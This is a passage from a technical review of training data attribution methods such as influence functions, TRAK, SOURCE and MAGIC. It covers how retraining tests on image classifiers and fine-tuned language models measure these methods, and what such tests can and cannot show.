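On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but the measurement was at least as doubtful as the predictions. Like Koh and Liang, they removed an image and continued training from the finished parameters rather than retraining from scratch. They trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) and, as a control, did the same with nothing removed. In the control, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose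 by 0.066, so extra training alone could easily hide the effect of one missing image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

In a separate check, Basu and colleagues found that continued training and retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. Bae and colleagues are less confident in continued training as a shortcut, and warn that it may measure the effect of the additional steps if the network has not converged. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the fragility experiments and their validation procedures. Bae and colleagues cite it among several studies that found leave-one-out measurements unreliable because of randomness in retraining. The low correlations of 2020 therefore reflect both poor predictions and poor measurements, in unknown proportions.

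Ilyas and colleagues replaced single removals with random subsets and trained far more models. On CIFAR-10 alone they trained 3,150,000:

| Share of CIFAR-10 in each subset | Models trained |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,500,000 |
| 20 per cent | 750,000 |
| 50 per cent | 300,000 |
| 75 per cent | 600,000 |

Ilyas and colleagues trained another 825,000 models on FMoW. Training this many models was possible because a ResNet-9 reached 90 per cent accuracy after 17 seconds of training on half of CIFAR-10. One machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 such models a day, so it could train the 300,000 models that used half the data in about a week. They fitted a separate datamodel for each of the 60,000 test and training images, and released the predictions of all the trained models.

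Four of TRAK's five authors had also worked on datamodels, and Park and colleagues kept ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10 when they introduced the LDS. They worked mainly on CIFAR-2 while designing TRAK, because it is smaller and has only two classes.

### An early test on text

Two years before TRAK, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested attribution on text by retraining in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and on 10,000 examples from MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. They compared three versions of representation similarity with influence functions and four related methods. For each of 50 test items per dataset, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained BERT, and measured how much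 the probability of the originally predicted class fell. With eight methods, two removal sizes and two datasets, this required retraining BERT 1,600 times, assuming one run per removal.

Removing 500 random examples barely changed the predictions. On SST-2, removing the 500 highest-ranked examples lowered the probability by 0.43 to 0.54, depending on the method. A similarity method produced the largest drop, and influence functions produced one almost as large. On MNLI, a similarity method did best when 50 examples were removed. When 500 were removed, a simple gradient dot product lowered the probability by 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the best similarity method.

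Pezeshkpour and colleagues concluded that simple similarity was surprisingly competitive. Their results support this, but they applied the gradient methods only to BERT's last layer. Influence rankings from the last layer agreed closely with those from the top five layers, but they could not extend the comparison to the whole network. Their test also covered only the top of each ranking. Park and colleagues later found that representation similarity was very poor at predicting the effects of training on random subsets of the data, including for text, but it could still be able to find a few hundred important examples.

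Another of their tests used a model flaw specific to language. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. When BERT got a test item wrong in this way, an attribution method should point to training pairs with high word overlap. The average overlap was 0.40 for random training pairs, 0.43 for the pairs ranked highest by influence functions, and 0.56 for those ranked highest by the two best similarity methods. Gradient methods that scaled every gradient to the same length reached 0.55, which suggests that the other gradient methods probably did worse largely because a few examples had very large gradients.

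### Which explanations hold up?

Experimenters who explain their choice of task usually cite limited compute. Like Koh and Liang, Bae and colleagues used a tenth of MNIST for this reason, and they also capped the size of their text-classification datasets. Limited compute explains why the tasks are small, but it can't fully explain why they use images, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed that fine-tuning BERT many times was feasible by 2021.

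Image classifiers are easier to train from scratch. A CIFAR-10 classifier can reach about 90% accuracy in 17 seconds, and its 50,000 images are the whole training set, so a test can cover everything it learned from. A language model trained from scratch for 17 seconds would be too weak for attribution to be of much use. Text experiments therefore start from a pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining is the same in every run, so these experiments test attribution only for the last part of training.

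Until faster approximations arrived, attribution methods were slow enough to limit testing on language models. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed approximate influence functions for only the top five layers of BERT, each test sentence took about five minutes. At that rate, the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2 would have taken about six days. The approximation also became less stable with each added layer. A lack of software limited testing too. In 2024, Bae and colleagues left TRAK out of their WikiText-2 comparison because they could find no public implementation for language modelling.

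Image classification also has one label per example and one natural model output. The derivation of TRAK begins with two-class logistic regression, so classifying images as cats or dogs was a convenient first case. Targeted removal that aims to make the model wrong also requires a correct class. Bae and colleagues ran this test on 100 items per dataset, which required up to 1,800 retrained models per attribution method. But a sentence can also have a single label, and one of the datasets in this test was RTE, where the model judges whether one text follows from another. The convenience of a single label therefore explains a preference for classification over text generation, but not for images over classified text. Text classifiers did sometimes need adjustment. Park and colleagues, for example, removed BERT's last non-linear step before the output layer because it saturated the outputs and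 lowered the LDS.

Small, fixed training sets also only partly explain the concentration on image classification. CIFAR-10 is small enough for a datamodel to estimate a coefficient for every image, and every laboratory can download the same 50,000 images. But standard text-classification datasets are also small and fixed. Park and colleagues cut one of them, QNLI, roughly in half, which made it the same size as CIFAR-10.

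Label-noise detection is even less specific to images. In the original experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the errors faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss. The test requires labels that can be flipped, so it suits classification of any kind. Deng and colleagues' dattri benchmark also included text and music, but they ran the test only on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the text and music tasks have no class labels.

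Cosine similarity between gradients can't do better than chance on this test, whatever its other merits, because every example has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself.

Reusable banks of trained models explain why testing stayed concentrated on images better than they explain why it began there. After Ilyas and colleagues released the predictions of nearly four million models, anyone could test a new method on CIFAR-10 without training the comparison models. The dattri library added 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two MNIST classifiers, and 100 models trained on half the data for every task. One of those tasks used Shakespeare, so text then had a small bank too. Of the three earlier libraries that Deng and colleagues reviewed, one had no benchmark and the other two covered only classification.

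Experimenters also reuse each other's set-ups. Bae and colleagues followed Koh and Liang's set-up for MNIST and Park and colleagues' set-up for text classification. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also meant that a choice made for speed in 2017 still shaped experiments in 2024.

The most plausible explanation is that researchers first chose images because image models could be trained from scratch quickly, and that shared models, code and habits kept images in use after text experiments had become practical. No paper in the table tests this explanation, and most give no reason for choosing images. Training noise doesn't explain the choice, because CIFAR-10 was the noisiest of the three settings that Vary and colleagues measured, and a fine-tuned language model would have given more stable retraining.

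### What carries over to language

Lessons about measurement from image benchmarks should also apply to language models, since they don't depend on what the examples contain. For example, the weak signal from removing a single training example is as much a problem with text as with images.

The level of a score transfers much less reliably, even between image datasets. Basu and colleagues found far lower correlations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and Engstrom saw a similar gap between images and text when they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data. Existing methods had a correlation of about 0.25 with the true losses on CIFAR-10 but did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, while MAGIC was nearly perfect on both. Their test was demanding because they fixed the random seed and used each method to predict the losses of one particular model instead of an average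 over many.

The ranking of methods has been more stable across types of data. In the dattri benchmark, TRAK was the only method with a clearly useful LDS on the larger image task, the music task and the Shakespeare task. When each method could use only one training run, SOURCE ranked first on every image and text task that Bae and colleagues tried.

However, changing the training procedure can reverse the ranking of attribution methods even on images. Bae and colleagues relabelled 30 per cent of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and trained for three epochs instead of 20. Influence functions had beaten TracIn on the fully trained networks but now did worse. They also trained a network on digits rotated by several angles, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and tried to attribute its final behaviour to the first stage. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, and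 SOURCE did better than both. Language models usually go through several stages of training, and developers often stop before the loss has reached a minimum. A ranking from fully trained, single-stage image classifiers is therefore weak evidence about language models, and these two image experiments may be a better guide than the standard CIFAR-10 test.

Fine-tuned language models may in one respect be easier for attribution methods than classifiers trained from scratch. MAGIC works only if small changes in the weight of an example have smooth effects on the final model, which is often not the case in ordinary training from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training fixed this problem, as long as the method only had to account for data seen after those steps. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained for far longer. A method that fails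 on a classifier trained from scratch might therefore still work on a fine-tuned language model.

The baselines also differ in strength. In a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that similarity between raw pixels was a poor guide to influence. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. This measure therefore treats every training image with the test image's label as helpful, although many were harmful. Shared words are a much stronger clue in text, and BM25 has beaten TRAK at finding the documents that state a fact. An attribution method's large advantage over input similarity on images may therefore shrink or disappear on language.

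## What would a good test on language have to measure?

An image classifier gives one label to one picture, so designing a test of attribution for it involves few decisions. The designer of a language test has to decide what to measure in an answer that runs over many tokens, which level of the training text to credit (words, passages, documents or websites), and what to remove when dozens of documents may state the same fact. Two tests that make these decisions differently can rank the same methods in opposite orders even if both tests are sound.

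### The output

When a model answers the question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" with "3,475 kilometers", the narrowest output a test could measure is the log-odds of one answer token. This gives a well-defined number but leaves out equally good answers in other words.

The loss on the whole answer covers every token, but it can hide a change in how well the model predicts the fact being tested. Suppose the answer is a sentence of 21 tokens, one of which carries the fact. Removing a document might raise the loss on that token by 2.0 and, because the document had an unusual style, lower the loss on each of the other 20 by 0.1. The total loss would not change, even though the model had become much less likely to produce the token that carries the fact.

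Neither number shows what the retrained model would write. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, propose comparing the meanings of answers instead. The experimenter retrains without a document, generates a new answer and checks whether it implies the old one. The document counts as a cause if the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it is "3,475,000 meters", which is the old answer in other units. This is closer to what most users mean by a cause, but the result is only yes or no, so it misses any effect too small to change the answer's meaning.

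Some behaviours can be measured only over many answers, such as how often a model gives medical advice without a warning. If 10 per cent of answers do this, an estimate from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of removing a few documents. Reducing the error to 0.6 points takes 2,500 answers from every retrained model. Gradient methods also need a differentiable stand-in for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a few fixed answers, so a poor result may come from the stand-in. For work on biased text, Deng and colleagues suggest replacing the loss with measures of toxicity or factuality.

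### The unit credited

The amount of text that attribution should score depends on its use. Someone who wants a phone number deleted cares about one passage, while a publisher cares about all its articles together. According to Deng and colleagues, most studies score individual training examples, but some score single tokens and others whole domains. In language-model training, an example is often a fixed-length block that may hold the end of one article and the start of another, so its score can't be assigned to either article alone.

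Removing a token can mean deleting it from the text or keeping it and setting its loss to zero. Deleting "Canberra" from "The capital of Australia is Canberra" changes the context for all the text that follows. If its loss is set to zero instead, the word stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. A test has to use the intervention whose effect the scores are supposed to predict.

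Large units make testing easier. Eight groups of documents have only 256 subsets, so an experimenter can retrain the model on each one and know all the joint effects exactly. These effects don't show which document within a group mattered. Removing a large unit may also leave copies of its text elsewhere in the training data. For example, when many newspapers print the same agency story, removing one newspaper leaves the story in the others.

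### Fifty documents with the same fact

Suppose 50 documents state a fact, and the loss on the correct answer depends on how many of them, $k$, are in the training set:

$$L(k)=0.1+4\times 0.8^{k}$$

In this illustrative formula, each extra document removes a fifth of the loss that more documents could still remove. With no documents, the loss is 4.1, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 2 per cent. With all 50, the loss is 0.1 and the probability is about 90 per cent. The table compares the true rise in loss with predictions from two kinds of score, both calculated without error.

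| Documents left | True rise in loss | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.0006 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.0007 | 4.0 |

Each leave-one-out effect is about 0.000014, far too small to measure against training noise. The 50 effects add up to 0.0007, but removing all 50 documents together raises the loss by 4.0, more than 5,000 times as much. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and these documents are interchangeable, so each gets $4/50=0.08$. Adding up the Shapley values of the removed documents therefore gives the correct loss increase when all 50 are removed, but a badly wrong one when only half are.

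*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* shows how such scores are related. Let $g(t)$ be the average effect of adding one document when each of the others is present with probability $t$. The leave-one-out effect is $g(1)$, and the Shapley value is the average of $g(t)$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1. In the example, adding a document to $k$ others lowers the loss by $0.8\times0.8^k$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives

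$$g(t)=0.8\,(1-0.2t)^{49}.$$

The document's correct score depends heavily on how much of the other data is missing. It is 0.000014 when all the other documents are present, 0.0046 when half are, and 0.30 when a tenth are.

### What a sum of scores leaves out

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* also measures how much a sum of fixed scores loses when documents overlap or are useful only together. Its experiments fit several kinds of function to the outcomes of retrained models. A linear datamodel has the form

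$$\hat v(z)=\theta_0+\sum_j\theta_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if training group $j$ is included and 0 if it is not. One of the tensor-network versions instead adds up a small number of products:

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_j(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j).$$

The single product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ represents a question that the model can answer only if all four groups are present. The expression $1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$ represents a fact that the model can learn from either of two groups. The other version, a tensor train, replaces the products with a chain of small matrices, one per group.

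The main experiment trained small transformers from scratch to chain three additions, such as 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16. The training data had 24 removable groups. For each chain, three interchangeable groups taught one of the additions, three others taught another, and background data taught the third. The output was the log-probability of the correct final answer. The table's two middle columns give the share of variance left unexplained on new random subsets. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that taught one addition.

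| Function fitted to the outcomes | Unexplained, 512 subsets | Unexplained, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic (pairs of groups) | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of observed subsets barely helped the linear model, so its errors come mainly from its form and not from a shortage of data.

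On a smaller task with eight groups, kernel regression predicted the outcomes of new subsets with a rank correlation of 0.738. Converting the same fitted function to Shapley values and adding them up, as in an LDS, lowered the correlation to 0.386. The same conversion lowered the tensor train's correlation from 0.697 to 0.358, while the linear model scored 0.341 either way. An LDS evaluation using these values would therefore have rated the three functions as nearly equal, although the linear model predicted much less accurately than the other two. The LDS doesn't require Shapley values, and other scores might have lost less. The task was also built to contain strong interactions, which a sum of scores can't represent.

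Linear models fall short by less in ordinary fine-tuning. The seven-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-7B learned associations between sports and music from ten removable groups of four documents each. Across 88 subsets, the linear model explained 58 per cent of the variance in held-out outcomes, a single sum of products 67 per cent, and an ensemble of such sums 73 per cent. On news classification with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, results over all sample sizes favoured simpler functions over tensor networks. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for many fine-tuning tasks but fail where facts overlap or depend on each other. None of these comparisons included influence functions or TRAK, which also use information from the trained model.

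The near-perfect fit of linear datamodels on random halves of CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. A random half of a large corpus usually contains between 18 and 32 of the 50 documents in the example. Over that range the loss changes by less than 0.1, so a linear function makes only small errors. The same function would fail to predict the loss after removing all 50.

### How much to remove, and how to choose it

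Removing data at random almost never tests the loss of a whole fact. If each retraining leaves out a random 1 per cent of the data, as in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, all 50 documents that state the fact remain in about 60 per cent of the subsets. If each retraining leaves out half, the chance of removing all 50 is about one in $10^{15}$. Removing more data gives a stronger signal, but the retrained model also differs more from the one being explained. Deng and colleagues warn that additivity may also fail when much of the data is missing.

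Targeted removal can test a complete group of documents, but it understates partial success when the documents overlap. If a method finds 40 of the 50 documents, removing them raises the loss by only 0.43, about a tenth of the full effect, because the other ten still teach the model the fact. A fairly accurate ranking would look like a failure. A sensible design therefore removes sets of several sizes, compares each with random removal of the same size, and includes at least some facts for which the experimenter knows every source.

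Searches for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes an answer have a similar weakness. They usually remove examples in order of their individual scores, which assumes that the effects add up. Even if retraining confirms that removing the top 200 examples changes the answer, there may be a smaller set of examples that changes it only when they are removed together.

The training schedule also affects the result. In the addition experiments, every run had the same number of steps and the same batch size, so a model trained on fewer relations saw each one more often. Shortening training in proportion to the data would avoid this, but the model would then also learn less from the remaining data. A developer who would replace removed data with other text should test that replacement directly.

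### One model or the average model?

To allow for training noise, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two terms. If $\hat f$ is the predicted output after a change to the data, and $f$ is the output of one retrained model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

The first term is the reducible error, the distance between the prediction and the average model. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from the seed and which no attribution method can remove.

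For example, suppose that removing a document raises the average loss from 2.00 to 2.05, while the loss of individual models varies with a standard deviation of 0.20. Predicting 2.05, which is exactly right on average, gives an expected squared error of 0.04 against the loss of a single retrained model. Predicting 2.00, as if the document had no effect, gives 0.0425. With only one retrained model, it is almost impossible to tell which prediction is better.

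Averaging over seeds measures how a change in the training data affects the average model. With a fixed seed, as in the MAGIC experiments, the irreducible error is zero and the test measures how the change would have affected one particular model.

Whether a test should measure the effect of training data on one model or the average effect across training seeds depends on how the attribution will be used. A complaint about something a released model wrote concerns that model. A developer deciding whether to license a collection of books for the next model needs the average effect, because the next training run will have a different seed. Averaging accurate predictions for individual models over many seeds gives the average effect, but a prediction for one model can't be recovered from the average.

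Testing a single model requires an exact record of its training run. The model must also respond smoothly to small changes in its training data, a property MAGIC relies on. Without this smoothness, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, no method that adds up scores can predict the model well.

### Which stage taught the behaviour?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its own documents, and the model then names the company's founder correctly. If the model learned the name in pretraining, removing every fine-tuning document that mentions the founder would leave the answer unchanged, so an attribution method would be correct to give those documents scores of zero. A retrieval test that counted those documents as the right answer would penalise the method for these correct scores. Deng and colleagues describe two precautions that earlier studies took. One study used only facts that the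 model had learned during fine-tuning, and another fine-tuned the model on altered facts that were not in the pretraining data.

The effects of training data also change within a stage. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* split arithmetic problems with two to five operators into eight groups, trained models on all 256 subsets of those groups, and evaluated them every two epochs. Shorter problems contributed early to performance on five-operator problems, but the five-operator examples mattered most later. Around the point where the models learned the task, the combined benefit of the two halves of the five-operator data exceeded the sum of their separate benefits. By the end, the two halves were largely redundant with each other. Interactions between groups accounted for up to 66 per cent of the variation in outcomes during training and 22 per cent at the end. A score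 from the final model can therefore miss data that mattered earlier, and the additivity assumption may be more accurate at some points in training than at others.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this framework because the model generates much of its own training data. It writes answers, receives a reward for each and learns from the results. Removing one prompt changes the model slightly, which changes the answers it writes to later prompts, so there is no fixed list of examples to remove. A test might remove a prompt, a batch of graded answers or a rule in the reward. The papers that introduced TRAK, SOURCE and MAGIC report no retraining tests for this stage.

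### Support and cause

Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, the search for training data that caused a model to produce it. Whether a source supports a statement depends only on the statement and the source, so if two models write the same sentence, the same documents support it, including documents that neither model trained on. The training data that caused the sentence can differ between the two models, because it depends on each model and what it was trained on.

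The difference between support and cause is clearest when the model is wrong. *ContextCite* (2024), which concerns documents in the prompt and not training data, describes a model that misreads a source and makes a false statement. A search for support may find nothing, because no source contains the statement, but a search for causes should find the passage that the model misread. The same can happen in training, where a model might see an article saying that people wrongly believe a bridge collapsed in 1950 and learn only that the bridge collapsed.

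The table follows the uses that Worledge and colleagues discuss.

| Use | What it needs | How many sources it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving citations for an answer | Support | A few good ones |
| Checking a fact | Support | One trustworthy source may be enough |
| Paying authors | Cause | All of them |
| Confirming that deleted data has no remaining effect | Cause | All of them |
| Finding the data behind a biased output | Cause | All of them |
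| Fixing a false or toxic answer | Both | All of them |
| Showing that a model memorised a text | Both, with an exact match | All of them |

Worledge and colleagues include support in debugging because attribution methods may pick out training examples with no obvious connection to the answer, and removing those examples may not change the answer's meaning. This is a good reason to measure changes in meaning, but a weaker reason to discard unrelated documents, because if removing a document changes the answer, that document is a cause, whatever its topic.

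Redundant documents cause problems for uses of attribution that depend on causal effects. In the example with 50 documents, payments based on leave-one-out scores would give each author almost nothing for a fact that the model learned entirely from those documents. Shapley values would divide the credit equally. Retraining can measure the effect of removing documents, but it can't establish which division is fair. Near-zero scores are also weak evidence that deleted data has left no trace, because overlapping documents can each score near zero even when together they determine the answer.

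### A checklist for published results

Even a well-chosen test can give misleading comparisons. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution on language models, point out that results often depend on parts of the experiment other than attribution, such as prompt templates or rules that keep the selected examples varied. They also warn that studies may leave out simple baselines that work well. With those two points added, a reader can check a published result by asking:

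1. What number did the experimenters measure on each query, and does it capture the behaviour in the claim?
2. What unit received the credit, and did the test remove that same unit?
3. Could other documents have taught the same thing, and did any test remove them all together?
4. How much data did each retraining leave out, was the choice random or targeted, and did the length of training change?
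5. Does the result describe one training run or an average over seeds, and how many seeds and subsets does it rest on?
6. Which stage of training did the experimenters repeat, and could an earlier stage explain the behaviour?
7. Does the measure check the size of the predicted effects or only their order?
8. If the test has "correct" documents, do they support the answer, or is there evidence that they caused it?
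9. Did BM25 and representation similarity face the same task, with the same prompts and selection rules?

Quirke and colleagues, for example, tested the accuracy of MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText, choosing 50 test items and retraining the model 400 times. That is a large number of retrainings, but the result covers only fine-tuning data. They reported the LDS and Pearson's correlation, neither of which measures whether the predicted effects are the right size. The comparison can rank the four methods, but it left out BM25 and representation similarity, so it cannot show how much any of them improves on a text search.

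## How well do methods predict the retraining of fine-tuned language models?

MAGIC predicts almost perfectly how a fine-tuned language model would change if a small random part of its fine-tuning data were missing. Its linear datamodeling scores (LDS) on three language models are between 0.97 and 0.996, while faster methods have mostly scored between about 0.2 and 0.55. However, MAGIC's scores come from experiments with a fixed random seed, specially smoothed training and a complete record of the training run.

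### TRAK and SOURCE

In the 2023 test with BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, TRAK predicted the outputs of the retrained models better than earlier methods did for the same compute.

Bae and colleagues tested methods on four language tasks, three with BERT and one with GPT-2. SOURCE had the highest LDS on all four, both when each method used one trained model and when each averaged its scores over ten models. SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC because it uses six checkpoints instead of one.

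Averaging over ten models greatly improved the scores of TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. Bae and colleagues published the language scores only as a chart, but they gave exact numbers for FashionMNIST, where averaging raised TRAK from 0.08 to 0.26, influence functions from 0.30 to 0.45 and SOURCE from 0.46 to 0.53. The scores of TracIn and representation similarity barely changed. Averaging can therefore change a method's score by more than the gap between two competing methods.

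Bae and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked training examples for individual RTE items and retrained BERT. SOURCE was better than the other methods at finding examples whose removal made the model's answer wrong.

One RTE item shows how a helpful training example can differ from a similar one. The query pairs a report that Christopher Reeve's widow has died with the statement "Christopher Reeve had an accident", and the correct label is that the statement doesn't follow. The training pair that SOURCE ranked most helpful describes a fictional boating accident and has the same label. The pair it ranked most harmful combines a news report of Reeve's riding accident with the same statement as the query, correctly labelled as following. A text search would probably put the Reeve report first, without indicating that it might push the model towards the wrong answer.

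### How MAGIC works

MAGIC gives every training example a weight $w_i$, which multiplies the example's loss whenever it appears in a batch. In ordinary training every weight is 1. Setting a weight to 0 removes the example and leaves the rest of the batch unchanged. With the random seed fixed, these weights determine the trained model, so the loss on a query is a function $f(w)$ of the weights alone.

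Training is a chain of updates. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$. It includes the parameters and the running averages of past gradients that an optimiser such as Adam keeps. Each step adds up the weighted gradients of the examples in its batch $B_t$ and uses the total to update the state:

$$s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,g_t),\qquad g_t=\sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\,\nabla L(z_i;s_t).$$

If every update is smooth, the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the final loss with respect to every weight. MAGIC computes it backwards:

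1. After the last step, find how the query loss would respond to a small change in the final state. Call this sensitivity $\Delta_T$.
2. Reload the state and the batch from one step earlier. For each example in the batch, find how a small change in its weight would have altered the outcome of that step, and use the sensitivity to convert this into a change in the query loss.
3. Find how a small change in the earlier state would have altered the later one, and use this to carry the sensitivity back one step.
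4. Repeat until the start of training, adding up each example's contributions from all the steps in which it appeared.

The total for each example is $\partial f/\partial w_i$, the exact influence function for that training run. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is a plain sum:

$$f(w_{-S})-f(\mathbf 1)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ means that every weight is 1, and $w_{-S}$ sets the weights in $S$ to 0.

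To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0. The loss on an example with value $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step uses example A, with value 4, and moves $\theta$ to 2. The second step uses example B, with value 6, and moves $\theta$ to 4. For a query with value 5, the loss is then 0.5 and the final sensitivity is $4-5=-1$.

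In the second step, raising B's weight would increase $\theta$ at a rate of 2, so B's influence is $2\times(-1)=-2$. The second step halves any earlier change in $\theta$, so the sensitivity before that step is $-0.5$. In the first step, raising A's weight would also increase $\theta$ at a rate of 2, so A's influence is $2\times(-0.5)=-1$. The later example, B, has twice A's influence because the second step halves the effect of the first.

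These derivatives are exact, but predictions made from them are only approximate. When B's weight is lowered to 0.9, the predicted rise in loss is 0.20 and the actual rise is 0.22. When B is removed, the predicted rise is 2 and the actual rise is 4. B is half the training data in this example. In a real dataset, one example has a tiny effect, and a straight-line prediction can be accurate even when many examples are removed.

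The main practical difficulty is storage, because the backward calculation needs every earlier state. With Adam, one state of GPT-2 takes about 1.5 gigabytes, so storing every state of a 288-step run would take more than 400 gigabytes. Ilyas and Engstrom use the REPLAY algorithm, which keeps a few states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the others. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores about $\log T$ states and performs about $T+T\log T$ training steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version that stores about $\sqrt T$ states and needs compute proportional to $T$.

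### The results on Gemma-2B and GPT-2

In their largest experiment, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 300,000 examples from four collections of instructions and answers. They trained only LoRA adapters and measured the loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out a random 1 per cent of the examples each time. MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the retrained models' losses, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom do not state how many models they retrained.

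They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 512-token passages from Wikipedia and predicted the loss on 50 others. MAGIC again scored close to 1 for small removals, but its accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose towards 20 per cent. The straight-line approximation becomes less accurate further from the original dataset, as it did for the complete removal of B.

In the examples that Ilyas and Engstrom plotted, MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses well. The TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. An LDS does not measure how well a method predicts the size of the losses.

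### What the near-perfect scores depend on

The effect of removing 1 per cent of the data would be hard to detect if every run used a new seed. If individual effects add up, the variance due to the choice of subset is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the removal fraction, so it is about 25 times smaller at 1 per cent than at one half. The noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39 measured for GPT-2 at one half would rise to about 10 if the noise stayed the same. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would then have a correlation of only about 0.30 with single runs. Getting within 5 per cent of the noise-free score would take about 90 seeds per subset.

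Fixing the seed avoids this problem by testing predictions about one particular run. TRAK and EK-FAC cannot use the order in which that run saw its data, so part of their disadvantage comes from the fixed-seed test itself.

Training must also be smooth, which required a change to the optimiser. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so when that average is close to zero, a tiny change in the data can change the update greatly. To prevent this, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root, $10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2. Quirke and colleagues found that results were sensitive to this constant and used $10^{-6}$ for GPT-2. Anyone who had already trained a model without such a constant might have to retrain it, and the scores would then describe the new model.

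MAGIC needs a record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have. Quirke and colleagues note that, for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, they can apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

MAGIC's other limitation is compute. It needs a separate backward calculation for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query, MAGIC can still be faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which must process the whole training set before they can score anything. But for 50 queries, it takes as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC take little more than they do for one.

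If someone already knows which documents to remove, retraining once without them takes less compute than MAGIC and gives the actual answer. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible removals, because one calculation covers all of them.

### An independent replication

Quirke and colleagues wrote the first open-source version of MAGIC and repeated the GPT-2 experiment, comparing four methods using 400 retrained models and 50 queries. They copied the published settings except for the constant in Adam and the batch size, which Ilyas and Engstrom had not specified.

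MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, and their 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. MAGIC accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the retrained losses, SOURCE for 19 per cent, EK-FAC for 9 per cent and TrackStar for 4 per cent. These percentages are squared Pearson correlations and give a rough idea of the practical difference.

All four methods predict the effect of a removal by adding up individual scores. MAGIC's sums were nearly perfect, so the other methods' errors in this experiment must come mostly from the scores themselves rather than from adding them up. Those methods either approximate the derivative too roughly or estimate something other than the effect in this particular run. SOURCE replaces hundreds of steps with a few segments, and EK-FAC treats the final model as if training had reached a minimum. TrackStar also compresses the gradient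 of each part of the network to 1,024 numbers.

The optimiser is another possible source of error, because many attribution formulas assume simpler updates than Adam's. In 2026 Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence for AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used to train language models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as following an example's effect through AdamW's running averages, its separate scaling of each parameter and its weight decay. If a large part of SOURCE's error comes from the optimiser, a method like this should recover some of the lost accuracy with less computation than MAGIC.

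### Why EK-FAC scores 0.26 in one test and 0.46 in another

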